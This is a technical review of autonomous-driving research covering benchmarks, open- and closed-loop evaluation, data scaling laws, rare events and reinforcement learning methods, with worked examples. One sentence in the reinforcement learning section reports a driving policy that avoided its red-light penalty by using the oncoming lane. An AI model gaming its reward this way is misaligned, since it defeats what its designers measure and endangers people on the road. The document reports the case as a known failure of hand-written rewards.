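AutoAgent0 adds checks around a policy without changing the policy. A rule-based program examines each planned path for likely collisions and other faults. If it rejects all the policy's paths, a general vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, passing or reversing, and revises it until the program accepts it. This halved BridgeDrive's loss, so some of the gap can be closed without retraining the policy. But the vision-language model takes seconds to decide, and the team had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles. Perception still limited the results. When the checks used the true positions of objects, the average success rate of another policy, SparseDriveV2, rose from 83.4% to 90.3%.

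Retraining can help too. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive CARLA's standard training routes and collected the situations in which it crashed or was about to. An expert program with access to true positions tested other paths and speeds in a short forecast, and took over close to the last moment when it could still find a way to avoid a crash. The team then trained SimLingo on about 51,000 of the resulting examples, mixed with its original data. Its success rate rose from 55% to 66% on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes but barely changed on the familiar ones, from 79.3% to 80.0%.

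The extra training included no fully blocked roads, yet the new policy slowed and stopped at them, where the old one often drove into the blocking vehicle. This suggests that practice with near-collisions taught it something general about obstacles. But Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, which may also explain some of the gain. They found the two models comparable in early tests, but they do not give a Fail2Drive score for the newer model before the extra training. Chance is a less likely explanation for a gain of 11 points, because *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SimLingo's success rate varied by about two points in repeated runs on Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark.

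RoG-DAgger learns by imitating an expert, and the evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train corrections to the paths of a policy much like SimLingo. This raised the driving score from 18.4 to 39.9 and the success rate from zero to 25% on Longest6 v2, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark with routes of one to two kilometres. The tests covered only CARLA's standard situations, not Fail2Drive, so it is unknown whether this large gain would carry over to unfamiliar obstacles such as a hay bale or a wall.

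Policies trained by reinforcement learning also encounter unfamiliar situations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves, on maps other than CARLA's. In CARLA, they left the route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%. Some turns there were probably unlike any they had practised. In one recurring deadlock, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle, met oncoming traffic and braked, and then neither it nor the oncoming driver did anything to resolve the deadlock. CARLA's simulated drivers did not negotiate as the copies in training had.

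### Would the same happen on a real road?

CARLA's graphics are only roughly realistic, and policies trained there learn from a small set of objects and events. A policy trained on three kinds of obstacle may depend on their exact appearance far more than one trained on recordings from hundreds of cities. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to real vehicles, but argue that the pairs measure a relative drop in performance under a controlled change, which does not require the simulator to be realistic in every respect. They add that staging hundreds of such tests on real roads would be dangerous and very expensive. They consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road.

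"Necessary" is too strong for a policy trained on real recordings, which might fail in CARLA simply because the simulator's images differ from those recordings. The argument is stronger for policies trained in CARLA. If a policy can't transfer what it learned about traffic cones to hay bales in a simple world, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a more complicated one. In either case, the 22.8% is not a valid estimate for a commercial vehicle.

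Success rates were low with photorealistic graphics as well as with CARLA's. *AutoAgent0* reports that DiffusionDrive succeeded in 21% of cases and SparseDriveV2 in 49% in NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic simulator with 280 dangerous scenarios. But these scenarios have no harmless versions for comparison, so the figures combine the effects of danger, unfamiliarity and the policies' general weaknesses.

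### Waymo's collection of rare events

Real recordings avoid the problem of artificial images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 segments from Waymo's driving logs, with scenes such as a falling scooter, a flock of birds on the road and cyclists losing control. Waymo says the dataset is about 12 hours long, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each add up to about 22 hours.

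Such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving, according to Waymo. Waymo estimated this by searching 6.39 million miles of logs with fixed rules and a language model that can also interpret images. The search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those. The 0.03% covers all the rare situations together, so any one kind is much rarer. The rules relied on labels from Waymo's software, so they may have missed events that the software did not recognise.

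In each test, the policy receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple route command, and plans the car's path for the next five seconds. Because there may be several good ways to avoid a scooter, Waymo asked trained raters to choose three different paths for each scene and score each out of 10. They deducted two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path in each scene had to score 6 or more, which meant it was good enough to drive.

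The Rater Feedback Score measures how close the policy's plan comes to a well-marked path. At speeds above 11 metres per second, a plan gets the path's full mark, *s*, if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The limits shrink to half that size at walking pace. Outside them, the plan gets

*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the error divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. The calculation uses the rated path that gives the highest result at each of the two times, averages the two results, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

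Suppose a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds, and no other rated path is closer. Then *d* is 1.5 and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 at that point, and its final score is 6.6.

Because the minimum score is 4, a plan to drive into a wall can get the same score as a safe plan that no rater happened to choose, so an average of 8 doesn't show how often a policy would crash. The dataset also has no matching set of ordinary scenes. Researchers can use it to rank policies in rare situations, but not to measure how much worse those policies drive there than in ordinary ones.

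Scores have risen slowly. In 2025, Poutine, the best policy with a detailed report, reached 7.99 after reinforcement learning with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward. *DriveMA* (2026) used the same kind of reward and reached 8.08. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reached 8.14, the best published result by October 2026. It added a small controller, trained on 120 scenes with raters' marks, to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. All three systems used raters' marks in training, so some of their improvement on the hidden test scenes may come from learning what these particular raters prefer.

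### When open-loop scores mislead

WOD-E2E is an open-loop test, meaning the car's plan is scored but never carried out. Waymo chose this design because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters by running policies trained in NAVSIM in closed loop for 4 to 16 seconds. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores dropped sharply once a drive lasted longer than the policy's plan.

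Part of the problem was that images in a new simulator look different, which the team could largely correct by adjusting the network's internal features. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the training objective. Open-loop training scores a complete plan against a fixed future, but a moving car follows only the first part of each plan before making another, and other drivers respond to what it does.

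BridgeSim also estimates how much worse policies drive in dangerous conditions. It ran the same scenes once with simulated drivers who kept a sensible distance and once with drivers who behaved dangerously. The three policies' driving scores were 12% to 15% lower with the dangerous drivers. DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, had the lowest scores. With the sensible drivers it scored 31.9, while the original, trained by imitation, scored 45.3. Reinforcement learning evidently does not guarantee better closed-loop driving, at least when the policy trained in an environment where traffic doesn't react.

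*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) points out that researchers keep looking for open-loop scores that predict closed-loop driving because closed-loop tests are expensive and their results vary a lot. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance in photorealistic simulators, so the problem is not limited to CARLA.

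KE:SAI ran py123d_garage on six benchmarks without changing its weights. On each, it performed about as well as the best published policy that had also learned only by imitation and had not been tuned for that benchmark. A change of test environment therefore need not make driving much worse if the training data are varied. But these results compare the policy with other policies, so they don't show how much worse it drives in rare situations than in ordinary ones. The training data also included about seven hours from the training scenes of one of the benchmarks, AlpaSim.

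In an outside comparison, *Lao Siji* (2026) ranked py123d_garage behind several competitors in NAVSIM but ahead of them in the closed-loop benchmarks AlpaSim and Odyssey. It lists the policy as having had closed-loop training, which KE:SAI's published recipe does not include, so it may have tested another version. Steering failures outnumbered frontal collisions by at least 2.5 to 1 in policies without closed-loop training, but were about as common as frontal collisions in the two policies with it. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, because a policy that has never practised correcting its own drift is likely to wander sideways before it hits anything in front.

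## Does collecting more driving data close the gap?

More data makes a policy copy human drivers more accurately, but each improvement takes much more driving than the last. In several closed-loop tests, the gains slowed or stopped early. For rare events, the number of recorded examples matters more than the total hours. A large fleet collects such examples, but recording 100 examples of an event that happens once per million miles takes about 100 million miles of driving.

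### The case for scale

Ten test cars that each drive 200 miles a day would encounter a once-per-million-miles event about every 500 days. Waymo, whose fleet drives millions of miles a week, says it handles "one in a million" events every week.

Developers also have some reason to expect steady returns from extra recordings. The error of a neural network often falls with the amount of training data along a power law,

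error = *βx*^*c*,

where *x* is the amount of data, *β* is a constant and the exponent *c* is negative. Multiplying the data by a given factor then always multiplies the error by the same factor.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of one policy on datasets ranging from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest containing about 30,000 hours of driving. In open-loop tests, the policy's error, measured as its average distance from the human path, followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188. Doubling the data therefore lowers the error by only 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data (2^(1/0.188)). For the largest version, that would be about 1.2 million hours. This factor depends strongly on the exponent, and at −0.4 it would be 5.7.

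### When the curve has a floor

NVIDIA's researchers found an exponent of almost exactly −0.4, yet their policy had nearly stopped improving. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple policy that plans the next three seconds from a front-camera image, the car's current motion and a route command. Their ten training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, from more than ten countries, and they tested the policy in regions it had not trained on. The open-loop error at the end of the planned path fitted the curve

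error = 0.543 + 1.358*x*^−0.396,

where *x* is in hours and the error of the 16-hour policy is about 1. At 8,192 hours the curve gives 0.58. Even with infinite data it would never drop below 0.543, so this policy could never halve its initial error, and it had at most another 6.6% to gain. By the team's estimate, the next 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. Even these estimates may be too hopeful. When the team fitted the curve only to the sets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

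The size of the image network caused part of the floor. With a larger network, the policy did as well on about 3,000 hours of data as it had on 8,192 hours with the smaller one. A company that collects more recordings without enlarging its model may therefore see little benefit.

In closed-loop tests, Naumann and colleagues ran the policies on two simulated highways with little traffic and measured how far each drove before leaving the road. The distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling. Neither a larger planner nor altered training images helped. The team attributes the plateau partly to covariate shift, which more recordings of good human driving do little to correct.

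### Waymo's larger study

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users. The input was the positions and speeds of road users, the road layout and the traffic lights, not camera images, so the study covers forecasting and planning but not perception.

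The researchers increased the model size and the data together and measured error against the total computation used for training. The best use of ten times the computation was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. These figures come from exponents of 0.63 and 0.44, which describe how to divide the computation between model size and data. As computation increased, the training loss and the open-loop distance from the recorded paths each fell along a power law with a floor.

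For the closed-loop test, the team briefly retrained the models to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulated scenes, where some other drivers could react. A model failed a scene if it collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computation increased. But driving too slowly counted as much as a crash, so the result doesn't show how much safer the larger models were. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

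The two companies' results are compatible because they tested very different things. Naumann and colleagues gave a small camera-based policy more data and checked whether it stayed on the road. Waymo's models did not have to interpret images, and they were made larger as their data grew. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on 100 reconstructed scenes, navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed at between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

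### The curse of rarity

All these curves are averages over mostly ordinary driving. If an event occurs once per million miles, recording 100 examples takes

100 × 1,000,000 = 100 million miles

on average, and about 117 million to be 95% sure of getting them. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 25 weeks for the average figure. A random sample of 5.6 million miles, the size of Waymo's dataset, would contain five or six examples, and the 250,000 miles behind NVIDIA's curve would probably contain none. Fatal crashes occur about once per 100 million miles with human drivers, so 100 examples of those would take 10 billion miles.

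Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity also makes learning noisy. At each training step, the software averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Suppose that one example in 1,000 is a rare event that would raise a particular weight in the network by 1, while each ordinary example would raise or lower it by 1 at random. The ordinary adjustments cancel out in the long run, so the correct average is 0.001. But in a batch of *n* examples, chance throws the average off by about 1/√*n*. Reducing that error to 0.001 takes a million examples, 1,000 of them rare events. If engineers could set the ordinary adjustments to zero, 1,000 examples, including a single rare event, would give an equally good estimate.

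If rare events are a share *p* of the data, including the ordinary examples makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/*p* times as large. For one example in a million, that is a factor of at least a million. According to Liu and Feng, the usual ways of rebalancing a dataset work for ratios of up to about 1,000. The problem also gets worse as a policy improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng point out that a policy needs near misses as well as crash recordings to learn which actions prevent a crash.

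The proof makes two assumptions that are unlikely to hold fully at the same time. The first is that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. This suits Liu and Feng's earlier work, which trained simulated drivers to provoke crashes, but a new driving policy learns steering and braking from ordinary traffic. The assumption becomes more realistic once the policy has mastered ordinary driving. The second is that rare examples require adjustments of about the same size as ordinary ones. This is most plausible at the start of training, as Liu and Feng note, and less so later, when the policy's largest errors are in rare scenes. If each rare event in the example above required an adjustment of 10 instead of 1, removing the ordinary examples would cut the variance by a factor of 11, not 1,000.

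Showing the network its rare recordings more often also reduces the noise but, like weighting them more heavily, adds no new examples.

### Does ordinary driving prepare a policy for rare events?

People learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng mention, and cope with many situations they never practised. If policies could do the same, an estimate based on counting examples of each rare event would be too pessimistic.

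Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that more data can close the gap. They removed two of their 23 types of situation from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy's open-loop error was clearly larger in the missing situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference had mostly disappeared, and the policy did better at the highway obstacles than in some familiar situations. It had apparently combined fast driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles at low speed. But the training data included both skills, and some rare events require skills that the data doesn't include.

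Some harder skills can also require more data to appear. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, trained their CARLA policy, BevAD, on five datasets, each about twice the size of the one before. Giving way and merging emerged only with the larger sets, and the policy trained on the most data learned to move over for an emergency vehicle coming from behind. The planner's design also affected how much the extra data helped. A version that computed a single answer improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while one that turned random noise into a plan, as Alpamayo 1 does, gained about as much from each doubling up to the largest set. Some of the plateaus in earlier studies may therefore be due to the design of their planners.

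However, the emergency vehicle is a standard CARLA scenario, and the team could generate as many scenes as it wanted. BevAD's success rate was still 17.5% lower on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied policies that received the positions of nearby vehicles directly. Their imitation policy's closed-loop results levelled off at about 20,000 training scenes. They also trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict where a nearby vehicle would be a few seconds later. More data improved these predictions mainly for simple movements such as driving straight, and much less for turning or reversing. The policies learned to ignore distant vehicles, but before near-collisions they registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the prediction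 inside the network, its planned path often became safer, so the policy could respond to the danger but had not learned from ordinary driving to recognise it in time.

### Choosing which recordings to use

If the number of relevant examples matters most, engineers can increase it without enlarging the dataset. Zheng and colleagues did this for two types of situation in which their policy drove badly. One type, joining a highway from a side road, had 643 examples among 2 million. Adding fewer than 2,000 more, for a total of 2,569, cut the open-loop error there by about a quarter, with the size of the dataset held constant. The power law for the whole dataset predicts almost the same gain, 23%, from four times as much data of every kind, which would require 6 million more demonstrations.

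NVIDIA's MOSAIC, a method for choosing recordings automatically, applies the same idea to many kinds of driving at once (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*). It sorts ten-second clips into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips within each group. It then uses small training runs to estimate how much the policy's score would rise with *n* more clips from a group, fitting the curve *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/*τ*)), where *a* is the most that the group can add and *τ* sets how quickly the gains run out. MOSAIC repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest estimated gain. In one experiment, it began with Boston and Singapore, moved to Pittsburgh as their benefits faded, and started on Las Vegas only after about 2,500 of the 4,000 selections.

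The scores below are for NAVSIM's rule-based test, out of 100.

| Clips added | Chosen at random | Policy most uncertain | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 84.3 |

MOSAIC needed only 15% to 18% as many clips as random selection to reach the same score. That share hardly changed as the budget grew, so selection shifted the curve of score against clips but did not make it much steeper. Selecting the clips on which the policy was most uncertain, an obvious way to look for rare events, did worse than random selection. Selecting the clips on which the policy scored lowest worked well up to about 800 clips and then fell behind MOSAIC.

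These results don't show that MOSAIC helps with rare events, because the test measured average performance in NAVSIM. Data selection may also matter less in other kinds of training, since *Lao Siji* reports negative results for it when further training a driver-assistance model in closed loop. Selection also can't supply events that nobody recorded. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tries to fill such gaps by converting ordinary single-camera videos into multi-camera training scenes. The added scenes made policies more robust in closed-loop tests, but the gain depended on how closely the scenes matched the target situations.

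### What a larger fleet can add

Tesla's customers have driven 6.5 billion miles with its system switched on. An event that happens once per million miles should have occurred about 6,500 times over that distance, which is enough for a useful training set if the company can find and save the examples, but one that happens once per billion miles should have occurred only six or seven times, which is too few. A fleet ten times as large could record enough examples of events that are ten times as rare, but it would still record too few of even rarer ones.

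A fleet also records the drivers around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users and found that ten miles of observing them were worth two to three miles of recordings from the car's own driver. These observations could help with rare manoeuvres that a careful safety driver never performs, although they all came from Waymo's cars.

More recordings should therefore keep improving ordinary driving if the models grow too, and should help them learn more of the moderately rare events. But more recordings can't be expected to cover every kind of event or to do much about covariate shift. Waymo says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and its cars drive tens of billions of miles in simulation.

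## What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its own driving, including crashes and near misses that nobody recorded. In simulated tests on difficult traffic, adding it to imitation cut failures by 38% in one study and collisions by 61% in another. But a policy learns only what the reward measures, and engineers write most rewards by hand. Some of the resulting policies were so cautious that they got stuck, and one avoided the penalty for running red lights by using the oncoming lane. Almost all the measured gains come from harder examples of familiar situations, not from kinds of situations missing from the training data.

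### Roll out, score, compare, update

Training usually starts from a policy that can already drive by imitation, and repeats four steps:

1. The policy drives through a scene, or draws several plans for it. It picks actions at random according to its own probabilities, so it sometimes tries actions that it rates as unlikely.
2. A program scores what happened, using the reward.
3. The program computes each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation.
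4. Training adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

The updated policy then drives again. If it drifts towards the kerb, the next batch of training data includes its attempts to steer back.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey these methods and give a general objective for them. Written as something to maximise, it is

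*J* = E[*R*(*τ*)] − *λ* KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *τ* is a drive or plan that the policy π produces, *R*(*τ*) is its total reward, and E is the average over many such drives. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the policy as it was after imitation. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(*a* | *o*) / π₀(*a* | *o*))],

averaged over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as the new one favours actions that the old one rarely chose. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the driving human-like and helps to preserve skills that the policy already has.

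### Two ways past a parked van

Suppose a delivery van blocks half the lane and a car is approaching from the other direction. After imitation, the policy pulls out immediately 80% of the time and waits 20% of the time. The policy tries each manoeuvre once in simulation, and a simple reward scores them:

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out now | −3.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
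| Wait, then pass | 0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Waiting is slower and involves some braking, but it scores 2.8 points higher than pulling out because it avoids the crash. If the engineers had set the collision penalty at 0.1 instead of 3, pulling out would have scored 0.9, and training would have taught the policy to hit the oncoming car.

The best policy under the objective above multiplies the old odds between two actions by e^(Δ*R*/*λ*), where Δ*R* is the difference in their rewards. With *λ* at 0.04, a difference of 2.8 in favor of waiting makes waiting practically certain. A difference of 0.01, perhaps from slightly smoother steering, raises the odds of the better action by only 28%. The penalty has little effect when one of the actions risks a crash, but it stops the policy from changing its whole driving style for tiny gains in reward.

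Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older of the two common algorithms. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward still to come. At the van, an accurate critic would predict the policy's average result, 0.8 × (−2.0) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −1.44. The advantage of waiting is 0.8 − (−1.44) = 2.24, and that of pulling out is −2.0 − (−1.44) = −0.56.

The critic also helps to find the decision that caused a crash. At each step, PPO computes

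*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next state) − *V*(current state),

where *r* is the reward at that step and *V* is the critic's prediction. When the car pulls out, the prediction drops from −1.44 to −2.0 at once, so that decision takes the blame even though the impact comes two seconds later. The full advantage adds the *δ* values of later steps, with weights that shrink over time.

PPO also limits how much the policy can learn from one batch. If *ρ* is an action's new probability divided by its old one and *A* is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

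min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*),

where "clip" holds *ρ* within the given range. With *ε* at 0.2, the waiting example stops having any effect once the probability of waiting has risen from 20% to 24%, and the crash stops having any once the probability of pulling out has fallen from 80% to 64%. To learn more, the policy has to drive again. This matters because the old drives say less and less about what the changed policy would do.

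Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It draws several plans for the same scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one plan waits at the van and the other pulls out, the average reward is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so waiting gets an advantage of +1 and pulling out gets −1. The division removes the size of the difference, so two plans that differ by only 0.01 in comfort would also get +1 and −1. Some newer versions weight each group according to the spread of its rewards.

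If all the plans in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues point out that this happens often in driving, because imitation-trained policies tend to generate near-copies of one manoeuvre, and in routine scenes nearly every plan gets the maximum reward.

Reinforcement learning also cannot improve behaviours that the policy never tries, and this limit matters more in undertrained scenarios. If a policy would swerve around a mattress once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight plans contain a swerve. Training can make the swerve common, but it needs many groups to find it. If the probability of swerving is zero, the swerve never appears, and the formula for the odds leaves it at zero. Several research teams therefore force variety, for example by telling the policy to produce one plan for each intention on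 a list, such as overtaking or giving way.

### Waymo's early test

Trial and error involves crashes and takes a lot of driving, so it mostly happens in simulation. One of the training runs described below covered roughly 330 years of simulated driving in 21 hours.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to combine imitation and reinforcement learning on a large set of real urban driving data. It used more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's recordings from San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. The policy received the positions of road users, not camera images, and the surrounding traffic followed its recorded movements.

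Their objective added the expected reward to an imitation term that raised the probability of the human's actions. The policy could therefore learn normal driving from imitation, and the reward only had to cover safety. The reward began to fall when the car came within one metre of another vehicle or the road edge, so a gap of 30 centimetres to a parked car reduced it by 0.7. This graded penalty worked better than a flat penalty for each accident, probably because it also lets the policy learn from near misses.

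To find hard scenes, the team trained a classifier to predict which recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if a planner drove them again. In the hardest 1% of scenes, the policy trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning hit something or left the road 2.6% of the time. The best imitation policy did so 4.2% of the time, and a policy trained only by reinforcement learning 4.3%.

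The advantage disappeared in the full mix of scenes, where the best imitation policy failed in 2.5% and the combined policy in 2.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that a reward helps most where recordings are scarce. But the combined policy covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did, compared with 97% for the best imitation policy, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

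The recorded traffic also caused some of the failures. The team examined 40 failures from each policy. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitation policy's, the car was hit by another vehicle that was following its recorded path and couldn't react. Some of these crashes might not have happened on a real street.

### Practising in rebuilt streets

A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can draw what the cameras would see after the car leaves the recorded path. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour fitted to the recorded images. The simulator can quickly draw these blobs from a new position. The team rebuilt scenes from 4,305 short recordings of dense, risky traffic, and used 3,968 for training and 337 for testing.

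RAD trains a driving policy in three stages. The policy first learns to perceive by marking lanes and road users in images, then learns to plan by imitating 2,000 hours of human driving. In the third stage, it drives in the rebuilt scenes and learns by PPO, alternating with regular imitation steps to keep it close to human driving. The perception layers stay fixed during the last two stages.

The reward penalises four events: hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and turning too far from that path's direction. Each event ends the drive, because the images become unreliable afterwards. A wide swerve that avoids a crash could still be penalised for leaving the human driver's path.

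The balance between reinforcement and imitation made a large difference:

| Reinforcement steps : imitation steps | Test scenes with a collision | Distance from human path, compared with imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 (imitation only) | 22.9% | – |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | +15% |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | +8% |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | +36% |
| 1 : 0 (reinforcement only) | 14.3% | +45% |

With four reinforcement steps per imitation step, the car crashed in about 30 of the 337 scenes, a large drop from 77 with imitation alone. The best ratio is less certain, because 4:1 and 8:1 differ by only about 12 scenes, and the team seems to have chosen the ratio using the same scenes it used for its main result.

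With only the PPO objective in the reinforcement steps, the policy crashed in 24.9% of scenes, slightly more often than with imitation alone. PPO evaluates only the action that the policy chose, and crashes are infrequent, so the policy learns slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore added a more direct signal. If the car hits something ahead, training makes all slower actions more likely, and if an obstacle is on the left, it makes all actions further to the right more likely. The collision rate was 18.7% with this signal but without PPO, and 8.9% with both. Much of RAD's success therefore depends on the engineers' knowledge of when to brake and which way to steer, as well as on trial and error.

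As in Waymo's study, the other road users in RAD's scenes repeated their recorded movements, so a policy trained in those scenes can't learn that edging into a gap will make another driver slow down.

### Practising against copies of itself

In self-play, the same policy drives many or all of the vehicles in a scene, so the traffic reacts and changes as the policy improves. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, used self-play to train a policy without any human driving data. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the policy averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road and scored 92 to 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks.

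GIGAFLOW varies the reward from car to car so that the drivers don't all behave alike. One car might lose a full point for a collision and another almost nothing. The policy receives these penalty weights as input, so a single network can produce both careful and reckless drivers, and the careful ones get practice driving among the reckless ones. The tests used a careful driver's weights.

GIGAFLOW gives its policy the exact positions of all vehicles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) adapts the method for a camera-based policy. It introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws lanes as strips and vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles as plain boxes. Gigapixel produces images about 1,000 times as fast as a photorealistic simulator based on Gaussian splatting.

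Even so, reinforcement learning with a large image network was too slow. The team instead used PPO to train a small teacher, which received exact positions, over 25 billion steps. The camera-based student then drove every vehicle in the box world, and the teacher supplied a better path from each state the student reached, a method called DAgger. In a test with a smaller image network, DAgger needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning to reach the same score. Finally, the team retrained only the student's perception layers on pairs of real photographs and matching box images until both produced similar internal features.

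The team tested the student in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings. Its driving score, out of 100, combines progress, safety and comfort. A version that outputs a single path scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to imitate humans. A stronger version, which picks the best of 64 paths, improved only from 35.7 to 38.5, possibly because a network that already compares many options has less to gain.

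Self-play contributed a fairly small part of the improvement. In the box world, plain imitation led to a HUGSIM score of 18.6. Letting the student drive one car and learn from its own mistakes raised this to 30.1, and letting it drive all the cars raised it to 33.2.

The box world also leaves out much of what makes a scene unusual. Rowe and colleagues note that it cannot represent debris, odd obstacles, weather or lighting. A mattress in the lane would at most be another box, so a policy can learn to drive around an obstruction there but not to recognise that a mattress is an obstruction.

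### A teacher that knows where everything is

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) also uses a privileged teacher, but trains it in interactive versions of 922,703 recorded scenes from nuPlan. In half of the scenes, the other vehicles follow the recording. In the other half, most follow a simple rule for keeping a safe distance, so they brake if the teacher's car gets in the way. The simulator sometimes makes a car ahead brake hard, because hard braking is rare in the recordings. The teacher starts from random weights and never imitates a human driver.

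At each step, the reward is

*r* = *h* + (1 − *d*)(*g* + *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃*q*₄*q*₅*q*₆ / 110).

Here *h* is a penalty, which is 1 for a collision and about 2 or more, depending on speed, for leaving the road. The value of *d* is 1 if such an event has just ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and *g* is a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal point. The six *q* values are scores between 0 and 1 for lane changes, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision, and speed. Dividing by 110, the number of steps in a drive, means flawless driving earns one point in total.

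Multiplying the six scores makes it hard for five good ones to offset a bad one. If five are perfect and the time-to-collision score is 0.1, the product is 0.1, while the average would be 0.85.

In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, the teacher scored 94.3 on the main set of scenes with reactive traffic, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. The teacher then planned paths for about 100,000 recorded moments, and a camera-only student learned to reproduce those paths from the images. Unlike Gigapixel's student, it never drives during training.

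The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the recorded human drivers. This doesn't mean it drives as well as a person, because NAVSIM scores a single short plan and the student had learned to pick the path with the best predicted NAVSIM score. HUGSIM is a better test because Xiaomi did not tune the student for it. The student scored 39.4 on it, and 46.6 after training on 237,000 additional simulated scenes. An imitation-trained competitor that also used additional simulated scenes scored 38.1, although it had a different image network.

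Results on NAVSIM suggest that reinforcement learning helped by providing a wider range of examples rather than better driving in each one. A smaller student scored 93.9 when it learned from human paths and 93.6 when it learned from the teacher's. The teacher's paths helped only when they covered different destinations in the same scene, such as a left turn where the human had gone straight on, which raised the score to 94.4. The teacher can demonstrate what to do for any route, while a recording contains only what the human did.

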